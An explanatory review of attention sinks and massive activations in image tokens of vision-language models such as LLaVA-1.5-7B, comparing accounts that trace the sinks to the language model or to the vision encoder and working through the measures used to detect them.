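# Massive activations in the image tokens that act as attention sinks in vision-language models

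## Image tokens, attention sinks and massive activations

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes one vector for each. A small adapter called the projector converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors are called image tokens, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the words of the user's question.

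Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention, a set of numerical weights that determine how much each token takes from each of the others. When the model handles the word "bird", part of the weight falls on the image patches that show the bird. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that in LLaVA-1.5-7B a good deal also falls on patches that have nothing to do with the word. These patches stay the same from word to word, and they mostly lie in the background. A token that draws a large share of attention whatever the question is called an attention sink. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in these sink tokens one or two numbers, always at the same positions, are far larger than the rest. These outsized numbers are called massive activations.

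*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) lists caching, token pruning, attention redistribution and watermarking among the methods that use sinks in image tokens. Massive activations cause problems in low-precision arithmetic. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Google's Gemma-3 they exceed the maximum value of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, so the computation returns infinities.

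### LLaVA-1.5-7B, from pixels to tokens

Much of the work on sinks in image tokens uses one old model, LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2023) introduced the model, which is small and weak by current standards. It became the standard model to study because its training data are public and its design is very simple. Ngnawé and colleagues (September 2026) point out that earlier studies described sink image tokens in one or two models each, mostly LLaVA-1.5. Their own study covers 25 models.

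An image passes through LLaVA-1.5-7B in three stages:

1. **The encoder** is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It takes a square image 336 pixels on a side and cuts it into squares of 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 patches. Twenty-four layers then turn each patch into a vector that reflects both the patch and its surroundings.
2. **The projector** is a small two-layer network. It takes the 576 vectors one at a time and puts out 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, used a single matrix here. In both versions the output has the same length as a word vector, so the language model can take it in as if it were a word.
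3. **The language model** is Vicuna-7B v1.5, with 32 layers. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, its developers fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared.

Massive activations occur in the same places in Vicuna as in its ancestor, LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained without images.

### What a layer does to a token

Between layers, each token has a hidden state: a vector $x$ with $D = 4{,}096$ entries, or dimensions. A layer changes it in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward network (FFN), and each step adds something to the vector instead of replacing it:

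$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attention}(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_i + \text{FFN}(\hat{x}_i)$$

So if one layer writes a very large number into some dimension, the number stays there until a later layer writes its opposite.

Before each step the model rescales the hidden state. It divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector,

$$\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x[d]^2},$$

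and multiplies the result by learned factors, one for each dimension. This operation goes by the name RMSNorm.

Attention runs in several parallel units, the heads. For each token a head multiplies the rescaled hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight from token $i$ to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ lines up with the key of $j$:

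$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. This is the softmax function, and it forces the weights of each token to add up to exactly one. The head then adds up the values of all the tokens in proportion to their weights, and the sum, after one more matrix, goes into the hidden state of token $i$. Keys and queries settle where the weight goes; values settle what arrives. A token can therefore collect nearly all the weight and still pass on next to nothing.

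The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It maps the token's hidden state to a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 4,096 dimensions.

The sum in the formula runs over $m \le i$, so a token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In LLaVA, the system instructions come first, then the 576 image tokens, then the question. The hidden states of the image tokens, including any massive activations, therefore cannot depend on the question. The attention these tokens receive could still vary with the question, since the queries come from the text. In the image encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch.

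### Sinks in text came first

The term "attention sink" dates from 2023, when *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reported that language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The paper's explanation is that an attention head often has no relevant token to attend to, but the softmax still makes its weights add up to one. The surplus has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are the only ones that every later token can attend to. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model with an altered softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. This is equivalent to putting an extra token with an all-zero key and value in front of the text, which can absorb weight without adding anything to the head's output. The change reduced the effect, but the model still relied on other early tokens.

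In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received, on average, more than 30% of the attention. In LLaMA-2-7B, about 92% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and about 90% did on random strings of tokens, so sinks depend little on the text's meaning. When they trained small models from scratch, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then grew. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. This is decent evidence for the softmax explanation, though they say only that the phenomenon stems "at least partially" from it.

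Sun, Chen and colleagues described massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They fed short sentences to LLaMA-2-7B and plotted every value in the hidden states. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer were far larger than the rest. The largest was around 2,000, or some 10,000 times the median of about 0.2. These values occurred only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 long texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141, so its size barely depends on the input. The massive values appeared in the output of layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrank.

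Other models show the same pattern in different dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has its massive activations in dimensions 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B has them in dimensions 2070 and 3398, on the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of". These few fixed dimensions are the model's sink dimensions. In many models the massive activations appear within a single layer, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found, but in some, such as Phi-2, they build up over many layers.

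Sun and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2-7B spreads its attention fairly widely before the massive activations appear. From layer 3 on, most of the attention goes to the two tokens that have these activations. The text sink is the first token of the text, which is usually one of the tokens with massive activations.

Attention sinks are defined by attention weights and massive activations by the size of a number in a hidden state, so massive activations can occur without a sink. Gu and colleagues found an example in LLaMA models. When the input is one token repeated, every copy has the same hidden state and carries massive activations, but attention spreads so evenly over the copies that no sink remains. Sinks can also arise in other ways. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts,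 including a learned bias in the queries, and noted that architectures without any given one of the three still develop sinks.

### How a token can take the weight and give little back

In LLaMA-type models, RMSNorm links massive activations to attention sinks. If a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has a value of 2,000 in one dimension and values of size 1 in the rest, its root mean square is about 31, nearly all of it due to the large entry. Dividing by this reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.03. The small entries held whatever distinguished this token from others, and they are now close to zero. Sun and colleagues saw this in LLaMA-2-7B, where the two sink tokens looked like vectors with only two nonzero entries after normalisation.

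The key is a fixed matrix times this vector, so it is almost the same for every text and acts as a constant bias. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key attracts so much attention weight because most queries point in nearly the same direction as it does. The small angle more than makes up for the key being shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its score.

Sun and colleagues observed that scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores for the sink are slightly positive. The softmax turns this gap into a large attention weight for the sink. For example, if 600 ordinary tokens scored −5 each and one sink scored +2, the sink would take 65% of the weight and the 600 others would share the remaining 35%.

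The sink's value vector is computed from the same hidden state, which the massive activations dominate, so it is also nearly constant, and it is short. The sink therefore adds little to a head's output even when it receives most of the attention weight. For example, if a head puts 80% of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 20% on tokens whose value vectors have length 1, the sink contributes at most 0.04 to the output and the other tokens contribute up to 0.2.

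Accounts differ on whether sinks contribute anything to the attention output. Gu and colleagues describe the sink as storing extra attention without contributing to the value computation. Sun and colleagues split the attention output into the part from sinks and the part from all other tokens, and found that the sinks' part is almost identical for every token in the text. They read it as a constant term on which the model relies. The two descriptions are compatible if the contribution is small and always the same. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. In the models it studies, which handle several kinds of input, sink keys and values have small norms but keep a definite structure and add a shared bias to all tokens. A model can also depend on the massive activations even if the sink's value vector is small. Setting the massive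 activations to zero wrecks LLaMA-2-7B, though Owen and colleagues found that the same edit barely affects some other models.

### High-norm tokens in vision encoders

Separate work had already found tokens with unusually large norms in vision encoders that had no language model attached. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels. Most of its output vectors had a norm, or length, between 0 and 100, but about 2.4% had norms above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times longer than normal vectors. In the largest version, which has 40 layers, their norms began to differ from the rest around layer 15, and the outliers appeared only after the first third of training. They occurred at image patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of uniform background.

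To find out what such a vector contains, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from a normal token and 22.8% from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image, by a wide margin on fine-grained tasks. Classifiers identified the model of an aircraft 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token and 17.1% from a normal one. On ImageNet, a standard set of a thousand everyday categories, the gap was only 69.0% to 65.8%. The researchers concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store information about the image as a whole. When they gave the encoder a few blank extra tokens, called registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

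Sun and colleagues interpret the same tokens differently. They found massive activations in DINOv2 and in the large version of CLIP, the family LLaVA's encoder belongs to. These activations occur at fixed dimensions, on patches that vary from image to image, and in CLIP they appear from layer 13 on. They argue that these activations are also constant biases. To support this, they took DINOv2 models trained with registers and replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removes anything specific to the image. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed; in the large model it fell from 86.3% to 86.2%.

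That experiment shows that the encoder can classify an image without picture-specific information in its registers, but the registers may still have held such information. These encoders also keep a dedicated summary token, the class token, which may have given the classifier all it needed. LLaVA's language model doesn't receive the class token. Its 576 image tokens are the 24 × 24 patches, so a summary of the image can reach it only through them.

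*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiments on more encoders and qualified the findings without overturning them. It found outliers in several small encoders of other families, whereas the original paper had found them only in the three largest DINOv2 models. On the small version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, the ImageNet category could be identified from a high-norm token 69.5% of the time and from a normal token 59.2% of the time, so the advantage also holds for the kind of encoder LLaVA uses. The study also found that some patches in one version of DINOv2 draw heavy attention without having a high norm, a distinction Darcet and colleagues had not made. It is still unknown why the norms grow.

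LLaVA's own encoder produces such tokens. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that typically three to five patches per image have a norm above 100, while most stay below 60. These high-norm encoder tokens need not have a large entry in dimension 1415 or 2533 of the language model, because the encoder's dimensions are not the language model's and the projector lies between them.

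### Two measures of a massive activation

Identifying the image tokens that carry massive activations requires a measure and a cut-off. Papers use two measures, which both take the largest absolute value of token $i$ across the sink dimensions $D_{\text{sink}}$ and differ only in what they divide it by.

Kang and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the token's own hidden state. The result is the concentration ratio:

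$$\phi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} |x_i[d]|}{\text{RMS}(x_i)}$$

They count a token as a sink if $\phi \ge 20$. The denominator makes sense because, apart from the learned factors, $\phi$ is exactly RMSNorm's output in the sink dimension, which is what the attention heads receive.

The other measure goes back to Sun and colleagues, who called an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Ngnawé and colleagues write this as the massive-activation ratio, with a median over all tokens $j$ and all dimensions $k$:

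$$\Psi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} |x_i[d]|}{\text{median}_{j,k}\, |x_j[k]|}$$

A toy example shows that $\phi$ and $\Psi$ can differ greatly. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one in a sink dimension and the rest of size 1, and the layer's median is also 1. If the sink dimension has a value of 30, the mean square is (900 + 4,095) / 4,096, or about 1.22, and the root mean square is about 1.10. Then $\phi$ is 30 / 1.10, or about 27, and $\Psi$ is 30. If the value is 2,000, the root mean square rises to about 31.3, so $\phi$ is only about 64, while $\Psi$ is 2,000.

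| Value in the sink dimension | All other entries | φ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 27 | 30 |
| 300 | 1 | 63 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 64 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 64 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 27 | 3 |

$\phi$ stops rising because the large value also appears in the denominator. The root mean square of a vector is at least its largest entry divided by $\sqrt{D}$, so $\phi$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 for $D = 4{,}096$. Once the value passes a few hundred, $\phi$ barely increases. The last row shows that shrinking a whole hidden state tenfold leaves $\phi$ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator shrink together, while $\Psi$ falls tenfold because the rest of the layer has not changed. A token can therefore pass $\phi \ge 20$ with a sink-dimension value of 3.

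The token with a value of 30 is a sink under Kang and colleagues' rule but an ordinary token under the older one. Two research groups studying the same image in the same model can therefore disagree about which tokens are sinks.

Two larger disputes remain. One is about whether the extreme values in image tokens come from the vision encoder or arise in the language model. The other is about whether these tokens matter to the model's answers.

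## The view that sink image tokens repeat the language model's own pattern

In the earliest of the main accounts, Kang and colleagues argue that an image token becomes a sink in the same way as the first token of a text, through a mechanism the language model already had before its training on images.

### The same patches for every word

Kang and colleagues started from attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which show how much weight a text token puts on each of the 576 image patches. For the word "banana" in "Is there a banana in the image?", some of the weight fell on the banana, but a few unrelated patches also got high weights. In another picture, "knife" and "cup" both put high weights on the same unrelated patches. The pattern held for all the words of the question and of the model's answer. Earlier studies had reported such patches, which Kang and colleagues set out to explain.

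They reasoned that if the positions do not change with the text, the cause must lie in the image tokens themselves. Because the image tokens come before the question in the input, their hidden states do not depend on it. But very different words could still attend to different patches, so the fact that they all attend to the same few needs an explanation.

Kang and colleagues then compared the hidden states of three tokens in the same layer: a patch that the word referred to, an unrelated patch with a high weight, and the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the input and acts as the text sink. The unrelated patch and the beginning-of-sequence token both peaked in dimensions 1415 and 2533, but the relevant patch did not. Its concentration ratio φ was 5.8, while the other two tokens had values of 51.6 and 54.7.

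These numbers are easier to read as shares. The square of φ, divided by the number of dimensions, is the fraction of a token's squared length that lies in its largest sink dimension:

$$s_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{D}$$

With $D = 4{,}096$, a φ of 5.8 means that this one dimension holds 0.8% of the squared length. At 51.6 it holds 65%.

### How the method picks out sink tokens

The method takes the sink dimensions from the text-only base model. Sun and colleagues had already published them for the LLaMA-2 family. The method chooses the dimensions without using images, which makes the match with the image tokens more convincing.

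The next step is to compute φ for every image token at the input of every layer, so the same token can count as a sink in one layer but not in another.

To test whether φ is related to attention, Kang and colleagues took ten questions from each of ten categories in MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning tasks. They plotted each image token's φ against the attention it received from the text. The tokens with high attention fell into two groups, one with low φ and one with high φ. Kang and colleagues identified the high-φ group as the unrelated patches and set the threshold at φ = 20. At that value, one of the token's 4,096 dimensions holds about 10% of its squared length, some 400 times an even share.

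The threshold of 20 is also based on tuning. The paper proposes a method that moves attention from sink tokens to other image tokens, and 20 gave the best scores on small samples of several benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether the same number suits other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Ngnawé and colleagues found that it selects only about 1.3% of the image tokens, or seven to eight of the 576.

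Some tokens in the plot have a high φ but receive little attention. Kang and colleagues count them as sink tokens but then disregard them, because a token that receives little attention adds little to the output. This is harmless for their purposes, but it means the rule detects large values in the sink dimensions rather than attention itself.

### The dimensions in six models

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison in five more vision-language models, which differ in size, architecture and training. In each one, the sink image tokens had their peaks in the same dimensions as the beginning-of-sequence token did.

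| Vision-language model | Base language model | Sink dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaMA-2-7B, by way of Vicuna | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, VILA-13B | LLaMA-2-13B family | 2100, 4743 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-7B | 458, 2570 |
| InternVL2-8B | InternLM2.5-7B | 3584 |

The dimensions in which sink image tokens have massive activations depend on the language model. VILA-13B comes from a different team than the two LLaVA models of the same size, yet all three have these activations in dimensions 2100 and 4743.

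Ngnawé and colleagues later remeasured the text sink's dimensions in 25 models, four of which are in this table. Their results agree with it, except that they list a second dimension, 3286, for InternVL2-8B. A measure that looks only at dimensions chosen in advance would miss image tokens with massive activations in other dimensions, so they repeated their count of images with a massive activation, using each token's largest value in any dimension. Across 25 models and 300 images per model, no image changed category. This gives no sign of a separate set of dimensions for images, though the count used the stricter ratio Ψ with a cut-off of 1,000 and could have missed weaker peaks.

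### Onset at layer 2

Kang and colleagues also followed the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B from layer to layer. The large values appeared in the image tokens at layer 2 and were still there at layer 20. The number of sink image tokens per layer showed a similar pattern, with sinks emerging in the early layers and persisting to the last one. In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations also start at layer 2 when the model reads plain text.

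Kang and colleagues connect this with work by Nicola Cancedda (2024), who traced the sink at the beginning-of-sequence token to the feed-forward networks of the early layers. They suggest that the same networks write the large values into image tokens, and that the values then persist. This is a conjecture, because their experiments did not examine the feed-forward networks.

### Mostly in the background, like most of the picture

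Massive activations in text often occur on tokens with little meaning, so Kang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in images. They used Pascal-VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of photographs with hand-outlined objects, and counted everything outside the main object as background.

| | Sink image tokens in the background | All image tokens in the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
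| Pascal-VOC | 90.5% | 82.9% | 7.6 points |
| MS-COCO | 93.7% | 90.5% | 3.2 points |

The figures in the first column are high mainly because, as the second column shows, nearly the whole picture counts as background under this definition. Tokens chosen at random would fall on the background almost as often as sink tokens do. With seven or eight sink tokens per image, random placement would put about 1.3 of them on the main object in an average Pascal-VOC picture, while the actual number is about 0.7. On MS-COCO, random placement would put roughly 0.7 there, and the actual number is roughly 0.5.

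Sink tokens probably do tend to fall in the background. When almost everything counts as background, there is little room for a large difference. Ngnawé and colleagues used a narrower definition, in which a patch is background only if it lies on none of the outlined objects. That left 60% to 75% of the image tokens in the background. In nine models whose image tokens reach much more extreme values than LLaVA's, the tokens with massive activations were in the background 12 to 24 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The difference was clearly too large to be luck in seven of the nine. Still, being in the background is a weak predictor of whether a patch will become a sink.

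### From shared dimensions to a shared mechanism

The argument for inheritance starts with the fact that fine-tuning a language model does not change its sink dimensions. They are the same in Vicuna as in LLaMA-2-7B, and they remain the same when further fine-tuning with images turns Vicuna into LLaVA. Kang and colleagues add that sinks in language models and vision encoders emerge only after a lot of training on a lot of data, and a vision-language model starts from a language model that has already had this training. The simpler explanation is that image tokens trigger the existing mechanism, not that training on images builds a second one that happens to use the same dimensions. The early onset is consistent with this explanation. So is Kang and colleagues' finding that masking the sink tokens hardly changes the model's answers, since text sinks also contribute little.

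The main text says the evidence suggests that both kinds of sink form by the same mechanism, inherited from the base model, but the appendix says only that inheritance is more likely.

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are about 8.4 million ways to choose two dimensions out of 4,096, and it recurs in models with quite different sink dimensions. Something in the language model must determine where the large values go. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found evidence for the language model's role in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, where the choice of language model largely determined whether a vision-language model had sink image tokens at all.

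But the text sink and an image token could have large values in the same dimensions without sharing a mechanism. Several layers of a language model can write to the same dimension, so the values could come from different depths and different weights. To check this, Ngnawé and colleagues located the layer that makes the largest change to the text sink in each of four of the six models. They measured how much that layer adds to an image token in a sink dimension, then looked for the largest addition by any later layer. The figures exclude image tokens that entered the language model with a value of 100 or more.

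| Model | Text sink, before and after the layer that writes it | Most that layer adds to an image token | Most any later layer adds to an image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 → 1,320 | 200 | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45 → 1,400 | 52 | 49 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40 → 4,640 | 19 | 72 |
| InternVL2-8B | 1 → 1,688 | 3 | 52 |

Kang and colleagues' conjecture holds up well for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second layer writes the large value into both the text sink and image tokens, and no later layer writes one nearly as large. However, the value is much smaller in the image tokens, about 200 compared with more than 1,300 in the text sink.

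The other three models do not show this pattern. In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, the layer that writes the text sink's value barely changes the image tokens, and the largest additions come near the end of the network. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two contributions are about equal, and both are small. The layer-by-layer analysis by Kang and colleagues covered only LLaVA-1.5-7B, the one model of the four in which a single layer clearly writes the large values for both text and image sinks. For the other three, the evidence supports the claim that image sinks inherit their dimensions from the language model, but not that a single layer produces both kinds of sink.

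### Why one patch and not another

Even in LLaVA-1.5-7B, knowing which layer writes the massive activation does not explain why it appears in these seven or eight patches rather than the other 568 or so. The dimensions it occupies cannot explain this either, because they are the same for every sink token in the model.

The behaviour of the text-only models gives this view limited support. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first full stop or line break also carries massive activations, which could mean that they occur on tokens with little meaning and that a patch of plain wall is the visual equivalent. But in LLaMA-2-13B they occur only on the first token, and image tokens are never first. If the larger model treated patches the way it treats words, LLaVA-1.5-13B should have no sink image tokens, yet Kang and colleagues found them there too. Something about image tokens must let them become sinks when ordinary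 words do not.

Being in the background also can't determine which patches become sinks. An average Pascal-VOC image gives LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly 480 background patches, and more than 460 of them do not become sinks. In a photograph that Ngnawé and colleagues show, one patch of sky develops a massive activation halfway through Qwen3-VL-8B, while another patch of the same sky does not. In the models they studied, the patches that later develop massive activations tend to be those whose vectors have least in common with the rest of the image. Once this is known, whether a patch is in the background adds little to the prediction.

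Kang and colleagues list how the model selects its sink image tokens, and how the sinks arise in training, as open questions. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier work in the field for using massive activations to detect sinks without establishing what makes a token become one.

The onset at layer 2 has two possible explanations. The first layers of the language model might single out certain patches by themselves, or they might react to a property that the patches already have from the vision encoder. In the second case, the language model would produce the large value, but the encoder would determine which patches receive it. One reason to suspect the encoder was that its high-norm tokens, like the language model's sink tokens, tend to lie in uniform background. Kang and colleagues mention this parallel but did not test whether the two sets of patches are the same.

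## The view that there are two kinds of sink, one from the vision encoder

Luo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patches that leave the vision encoder with unusually long vectors also draw a lot of attention in the language model, but their hidden states don't look like those of the sinks that Kang and colleagues described. They conclude that the model has two kinds of sink image token. An encoder-born sink leaves the vision encoder with an unusually long vector and still stands out after the projector. A language-model-born sink gets its extreme values inside the language model, in the same dimensions as the text sink.

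If this view is right, it limits what we can conclude from earlier experiments. Kang and colleagues masked sink tokens with little effect, but they chose those tokens by dimensions 1415 and 2533, so they would have left tokens with peaks in other dimensions unmasked. Luo and colleagues also argue, from probing experiments, that sinks from the vision encoder hold a summary of the image, which would make them poor candidates for removal.

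### From a long vector to a large share of attention

In their first experiment, Luo and colleagues used 300 image-question pairs. They measured the norm of every patch in the encoder, grouped the patches by norm, and averaged the attention each group received while the language model wrote its answer. Attention rose with the norm. The three to five tokens per image with a norm above 100 received about seven times as much attention as the rest.

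RMSNorm removes a vector's length before its key is computed, so length alone does not make a token a sink. The vector must also point in a direction that gives its key a high score with the text's queries. Length could still help indirectly, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A high-norm token would therefore keep its original direction through more layers. This would not explain why that direction scores highly.

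The cut-off at 100 looks safe. In CLIP-based models, the norms drop sharply between the last high-norm token and the first ordinary one, from 177.7 to 47.5 in one example. Benchmark scores also support the cut-off, though less directly. Luo and colleagues trained two small models of their own design with cut-offs of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and scores on the MME benchmark varied by less than 0.2%. A rule without a fixed cut-off, which sorts the tokens by norm and finds the last large drop, gave similar scores.

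A second measurement, over 1,000 image-question pairs, compared the average attention per token in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

- encoder-born sinks: 1.13%
- language-model-born sinks: 1.27%
- all other image tokens: 0.15%

These are probably shares of the attention on the image alone, because with four sinks from the vision encoder and seven or eight from the language model per image, the three groups of tokens add up to about 100%, leaving nothing for the text. If so, the encoder's sinks together receive about 4.5% of the attention on the image and the language model's sinks about 9.5%. The 560 or so ordinary tokens receive the remaining 86% or so, though each sink gets much more than a typical ordinary token.

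Luo and colleagues take the 1.13% as a sign that sinks from the vision encoder matter to the output. The figure alone isn't enough to show this, because the tokens' value vectors might be short.

### Peaks in other dimensions

Luo and colleagues compared the hidden states of the two kinds of sink by averaging the size of each dimension over 300 examples, at the second-to-last layer of the language model. Language-model-born sinks peaked in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as expected, while encoder-born sinks peaked in 982, 2494 and 3263.

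The same three dimensions stood out whatever the image, which is what makes them a signature.

The massive activation is faint in sinks that come from the vision encoder. Luo and colleagues identify sinks in the language model by the concentration ratio φ. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they use a cut-off of 20 for sinks that arise in the language model but only 4 for those from the encoder. At φ = 4, a single dimension holds 0.4% of the token's squared length, compared with about 10% at φ = 20.

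A value of 4 is barely unusual. If the 4,096 entries of a hidden state were independent draws from a bell curve, at least one of them would reach φ = 4 in almost a quarter of all tokens. Real hidden states are less regular than that, and the relevant patch in Kang and colleagues' example, which was no sink at all, had a φ of 5.8 in the language model's sink dimensions. The evidence for a separate signature therefore rests on where the peaks are. Under the same bell-curve assumption, three dimensions fixed in advance would reach 4 in only about one token in 5,000, so a peak that recurs in 982, 2494 and 3263 across hundreds of images is hard to put down to chance. (A cut-off is only a lower limit, of course, and typical values may lie well above it.)

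The faintness of the peaks that Luo and colleagues describe also explains why Ngnawé and colleagues found no sign of separate dimensions for images. Peaks of that size would be far below the cut-off that Ngnawé and colleagues used for Ψ.

Luo and colleagues suggest that Kang and colleagues may have mixed up the two kinds of sink when they moved attention from sink tokens to other image tokens. If the two signatures are really separate, though, Kang and colleagues' rule would have missed the encoder-born sinks and treated them as ordinary tokens, giving them some of the attention taken from the other sinks. Part of the improvement that Kang and colleagues reported could then come from this extra attention to encoder-born sinks.

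### Four models compared

Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis in three more models: two small ones from the TinyLLaVA family and InternVL2.5-4B. These models add two encoders, SigLIP and InternViT. In all four models, attention rose with the encoder norm, and the two kinds of sink peaked in different dimensions.

| Model | Encoder and language model | Attention per encoder-born sink | Per language-model-born sink | Per other image token | φ cut-offs (encoder-born, language-model-born) |
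|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | SigLIP, Qwen2 | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% | 4, 5 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B | SigLIP, Phi-2 | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% | 5, 25 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | InternViT, Qwen2.5 | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.32% | 3, 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP, Vicuna | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% | 4, 20 |

The paper reports that sinks from the vision encoder receive 3 to 10 times as much attention as ordinary tokens. This holds for three of the models, but in TinyLLaVA-3B the ratio is about 30. The paper also says these sinks receive attention comparable to or higher than that of sinks from the language model, but in TinyLLaVA-0.5B they receive less than half as much.

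The two cut-offs are far apart only in LLaVA-1.5-7B and TinyLLaVA-3B. In the other two models they are almost equal, because the cut-off for sinks that arise in the language model is also low. In InternVL2.5-4B, tokens above that cut-off receive only 1.7 times as much attention as ordinary ones, which is arguably too little to call them sinks.

InternVL2.5-4B has much weaker peaks than the other three models. Luo and colleagues attribute this to InternVL taking its visual features from the last layer of its encoder, where the high-norm tokens seem to fade. The other models use the second-to-last layer. The norm cut-offs fit this explanation, at 35 for InternVL and 100 or 120 for the others.

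But InternVL also has a different encoder and a different language model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layer. The language model is a serious alternative explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found hardly any sink image tokens in InternVL3-8B, whose language model is also from the Qwen2.5 family. Comparing the last two layers of InternVL's encoder would be a more direct test.

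InternVL's sinks from the vision encoder have weak peaks, with a φ cut-off of 3, but they receive more than twice as much attention as the sinks that arise in its language model. The height of the peak alone therefore can't explain the attention they receive.

### The dimension appears during fine-tuning

A LLaVA-type model starts from an already trained encoder and language model. Pretraining then trains only the projector, and fine-tuning trains the projector and the language model together. Luo and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in both stages, so a given image produced the same high-norm encoder tokens throughout.

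They saved a three-billion-parameter model at several points in its training and looked up the largest dimensions in the hidden states of its encoder-born tokens, for a given image:

| Stage | Training step | Largest dimension (value) | Second largest (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 | 2311 (9.2) | 393 (8.6) |
| Pretraining | 800 | 1773 (4.2) | 169 (3.8) |
| Pretraining | 1,400 | 599 (5.2) | 1662 (5.2) |
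| Pretraining | 2,000 | 1097 (7.7) | 1195 (5.6) |
| Fine-tuning | 400 | 743 (44.0) | 293 (18.2) |
| Fine-tuning | 1,200 | 743 (34.3) | 293 (17.3) |
| Fine-tuning | 2,400 | 743 (34.2) | 293 (14.1) |
| Fine-tuning | 3,600 | 743 (36.2) | 293 (25.3) |

During pretraining, a different dimension ranks first at every checkpoint, and none is far ahead of the next. By step 400 of fine-tuning, dimension 743 has a clear lead, which it keeps to the end. Dimension 293 is second every time. A smaller model behaved similarly, with a value of about 70 in dimension 490.

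"Encoder-born" therefore describes the token, not the dimension. Before it is connected to a language model, the encoder already determines which patches have high norms. The dimension in which these patches later peak becomes a signature only after the language model's weights begin to change, whereas LLaVA's language model already had dimensions 1415 and 2533 as signatures when it could only read text.

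The result also makes it harder to tell where the peak comes from. Because the encoder was frozen, the cause must be the projector, the language model or both. Training the projector alone for 2,000 steps didn't produce a stable peak, which suggests that the language model is involved. But the projector is still trained during fine-tuning, so it could have changed in response to the language model. Freezing one of the two while training the other would help distinguish their roles. Training the same model twice with different random seeds would show whether the dimension where the peak appears is arbitrary.

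This experiment used DIYSink, Luo and colleagues' own model, which has one projector for high-norm encoder tokens and another for all other tokens. The separate projector may make it easier for the high-norm tokens to develop their own dimensions. It can't be necessary, though, because sinks from the encoder also have their own dimensions in the standard LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has only one projector.

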